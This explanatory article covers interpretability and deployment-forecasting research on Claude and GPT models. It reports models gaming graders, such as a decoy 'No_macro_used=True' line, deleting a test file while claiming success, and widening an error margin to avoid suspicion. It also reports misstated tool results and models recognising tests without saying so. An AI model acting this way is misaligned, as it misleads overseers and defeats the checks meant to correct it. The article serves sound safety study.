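Bad training data also explained a stranger fault, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". While solving a geometry problem during training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that an area was 24 but then wrote 48. It wrote in capital letters that it had typed 48 again, and still gave 48 as its final answer. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48.

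An attribution graph, the kind of diagram that researchers used for the Dallas question, traced the 48 to a feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. At that point, the activation oracle described 48 as the standard answer. The tools confirmed the researchers' earlier suspicion that the model had memorised the answer, and showed how a memorised answer can override a correct calculation that the model has just written out.

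In another case, Opus 4.6 gave the right answer but misreported where it came from. An automated audit gave the model an arithmetic problem and a tool for running code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

The attribution graph suggested a more ordinary process than deliberate lying, which the researchers had considered because features related to deception were active in this conversation. The model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended more to that earlier result than to the tool's answer of 492.

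The timing supports this account, because the signs of deception appeared only after the model gave the wrong report. They were then fairly clear. The oracle described the reply as deceptive, and when the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the activations reflected the discrepancy after it occurred, and that a plan to deceive had not caused it. Such a plan would need a different fix, even though the user receives a false report in both cases.

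### Unwritten reasoning about a grader

Anthropic found less innocent cases in Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. The instructions for one training task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put a line that had no effect, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its program. The activation verbalizer described this line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other explanations mentioned what a grader would probably check, although the model wrote nothing about being graded.

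A second task asked the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, wrote that removing a file was different from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. For about a tenth of the tokens, the explanations referred to a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The prompt had mentioned a reward, so the idea of a grader was plausible.

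The researchers didn't test whether these representations caused the behaviour. They also found no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader, which they attributed to the autoencoder, as it may have been too small to learn one. That is plausible, but it shows how much these reports depend on judgement. In the tool case, the absence of deception features before the false report counted as evidence against a plan to deceive, though the tools might have missed something there too. The attribution graph makes the tool case stronger because it offers an explanation of where 491 came from.

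Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the cause in a toy version with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation and adjusted the activation to match. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did.

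This supports the claim that the model used the reward information it left out of its reply. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

Written reasoning sometimes reveals misconduct too. During one task, an early version of Mythos Preview was not supposed to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". The model's internal features helped Anthropic work out when the cheating began. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer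 appeared.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

A model may also represent that it is being tested without saying so. To measure this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and translated the activation at each one into words. If any of the 50 translations referred to a test, they counted the whole conversation as showing awareness of being tested.

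By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and some explanations named the benchmark. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

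The 5 per cent line is not very demanding. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, checking 50 explanations per conversation would flag about 5 per cent of conversations. With only 50 ordinary sessions for comparison, the true rate of flags in ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The translations are also often wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that their claims about the input text are accurate roughly 64 per cent of the time for general themes and 24 per cent for specific details.

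The researchers therefore checked whether the measure changed as expected. They strengthened or weakened a direction for test awareness in the model's activations on six evaluations, and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone puzzling over a sample in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

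These checks make it likely that the method detects something real, but its absolute figures are unreliable. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness of being tested less often than such awareness appeared in the model's written responses, partly because a 50-token sample can easily miss a brief remark in a long response. Yet Anthropic had earlier used the activation oracle on the same test, also sampling 50 tokens, and reported "very high" unspoken awareness. The method is more useful for comparing two conditions than for estimating how often this awareness occurs.

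Anthropic compared signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview during automated audits and during real coding work by its staff. After removing conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, it found signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in the audits. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In the coding work, it found signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent. However, the audits staged dramatic situations such as an impending shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes conversations might also cause more false alarms than routine coding. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

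### Why real use becomes the unfamiliar case

Suppose one model refuses to help with serious crimes, and another refuses only when the request looks like a test. As with the two parentheses rules, more tests cannot distinguish these models if the tests all look like tests, so the first unfamiliar input they receive will be a genuine request.

A model can recognise current tests when asked to. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model may not look for these signs unless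 asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned a possible alignment test in at most 27 per cent of its responses in any group of alignment tests, and in 0.018 per cent of its responses in real conversations.

Published experiments can add to this problem by entering the training data. In 2024, researchers tested a Claude model with a story about a fictional company, Jones Foods, that wanted the model to play down animal welfare. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format, its reply contained nothing from the story. But the activation oracle's descriptions mentioned Jones Foods and often gave the date as December 2024, the month the experiment was published. Repeating the experiment on Opus 4.6 would therefore test it on a familiar input.

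Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations of testing in Claude Opus 4.6, as they had in Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing one direction moderately increased bad behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Suppressing other directions had smaller effects. Blackmail stayed near zero, unlike in Sonnet 4.5, and so did sabotage.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make ordinary evaluations too optimistic. Or it may recognise a malicious request partly by noticing that the situation looks staged, and would do the same with a real criminal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing, because even after suppression it still fairly often recognised the blackmail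 test without saying so.

Outside checks can also fail when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. It found no serious misbehaviour, but the model wrote so often about being evaluated that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

### The goblins that no test counted

Some faults reach users because nobody is looking for them. ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is one example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by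 175 per cent since the release.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and usage data pointed to the cause. Responses written in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned them.

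The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training may have helped the habit spread, because developers reused some of the model's own responses as examples. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

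OpenAI solved this case by counting words, comparing groups of users and inspecting rewards, without examining activations. A "toxic persona" feature would have been unlikely to flag a harmless figure of speech. Even so, several models had reached the public before anyone found the cause.

### Forecasts from simulated conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to catch faults earlier by simulating a release. They took real conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used each kind's rate in the simulated replies as the forecast for its rate in real use.

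The prompts contained few signs of a test because they came from real users. GPT-5.2 showed awareness of evaluation about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and all three measures of it were within a factor of 2.6. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
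| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in the rate, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between their simulated setting and the real service. They estimate that without such differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

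Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. But they were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large in 12 of 13 cases involving forbidden content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

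The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released, then improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. The comparison is still fair because nobody could fit the forecasts to the outcome, but the final method has not yet been shown to work on an unreleased model.

The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it with an automated search of simulated conversations for that model. They describe it as the only significant new misalignment they know of in that series of releases. The goblin mentions appeared in the same release, but a verbal habit doesn't count as misalignment. The simulated replies presumably mentioned goblins too, so a developer could have found this by comparing word counts, but only after deciding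 that odd vocabulary was worth checking.

Models that act through tools are harder to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model generate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model worked without these materials, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

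### How rare a fault can be and still escape

A sample of conversations has a limit below which faults go unnoticed, and Williams and colleagues calculated theirs for the check they ran after GPT-5.4's release. They examined about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that their search would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 35,000. The expected number of cases is then

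700,000 / 35,000 = 20

When 20 cases are expected, the chance of seeing fewer than ten is only 0.5 per cent. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance of missing any kind that common is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 per cent. The check could easily miss a rarer kind. With 200,000 conversations, about as many as they had from each earlier model, the same calculation gives a limit of one in 10,000.

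A fault that affects one in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations, but a simulation of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Running more conversations soon becomes impractical, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

For example, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and that a model gives a harmful answer in one in 1,000 of those. A developer could test 100,000 conversations about dangerous chemicals and would expect about 100 harmful answers. The estimate for ordinary use is then

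(100 / 100,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 in 10 million

An ordinary sample would need about a billion conversations to produce as many cases. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and this estimate leaves out any failures on subjects that look harmless.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a more exact version of the problem in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). They tried to estimate how often small transformers would choose a particular unlikely word, given a precise description of the possible inputs. One group of methods searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected for the search. Another extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Both groups outperformed plain sampling, and the search methods did best. Neither solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can precisely describe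 what users will send.

In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each test prompt, even if that probability was tiny. The highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt. The rise was regular enough for them to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This could warn a developer that a model which looks safe in a small trial will cause harm once it is widely used. But the developer has to name the harmful behaviour beforehand, and the trend may not hold if people start using the model for something new.

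### Which investigations reach the public

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of these cases to publish. Companies usually don't publish investigations that fail, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the published cases. The blind audit of the grader-exploiting model, which definitely had a fault, gives some idea of the rate. According to The Decoder, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no training data found the root cause in only 12 per cent of runs, though the other tools did far worse.

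Some kinds of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, became more common in Mythos Preview during its later training. Anthropic reported that its researchers mostly could not trace these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features changed as training went on. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases. Together with the goblin case, this suggests that developers should search the data and rewards before starting a long study of activations.

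Outsiders have little chance to check any of this. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an independent review, objects that outside testers had only days with the model and that most of the evaluation consisted of Claude judging Claude. The judge could then share the model's blind spots. In the study of test awareness, the researchers limited this risk by grading 186 explanations themselves, and they agreed with the automated grader on 97 per cent. Outsiders can't repeat the internal experiments without the model's parameters, which Anthropic doesn't release, although its researchers have published their code and trained autoencoders for several open models.

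Simulated deployment is easier to repeat because it needs only conversations and access to a model's replies. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, and were right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would behave better. An outside group could use this method to roughly check a company's figures for misbehaviour, but it has no comparable way to check an explanation based on a closed model's activations.
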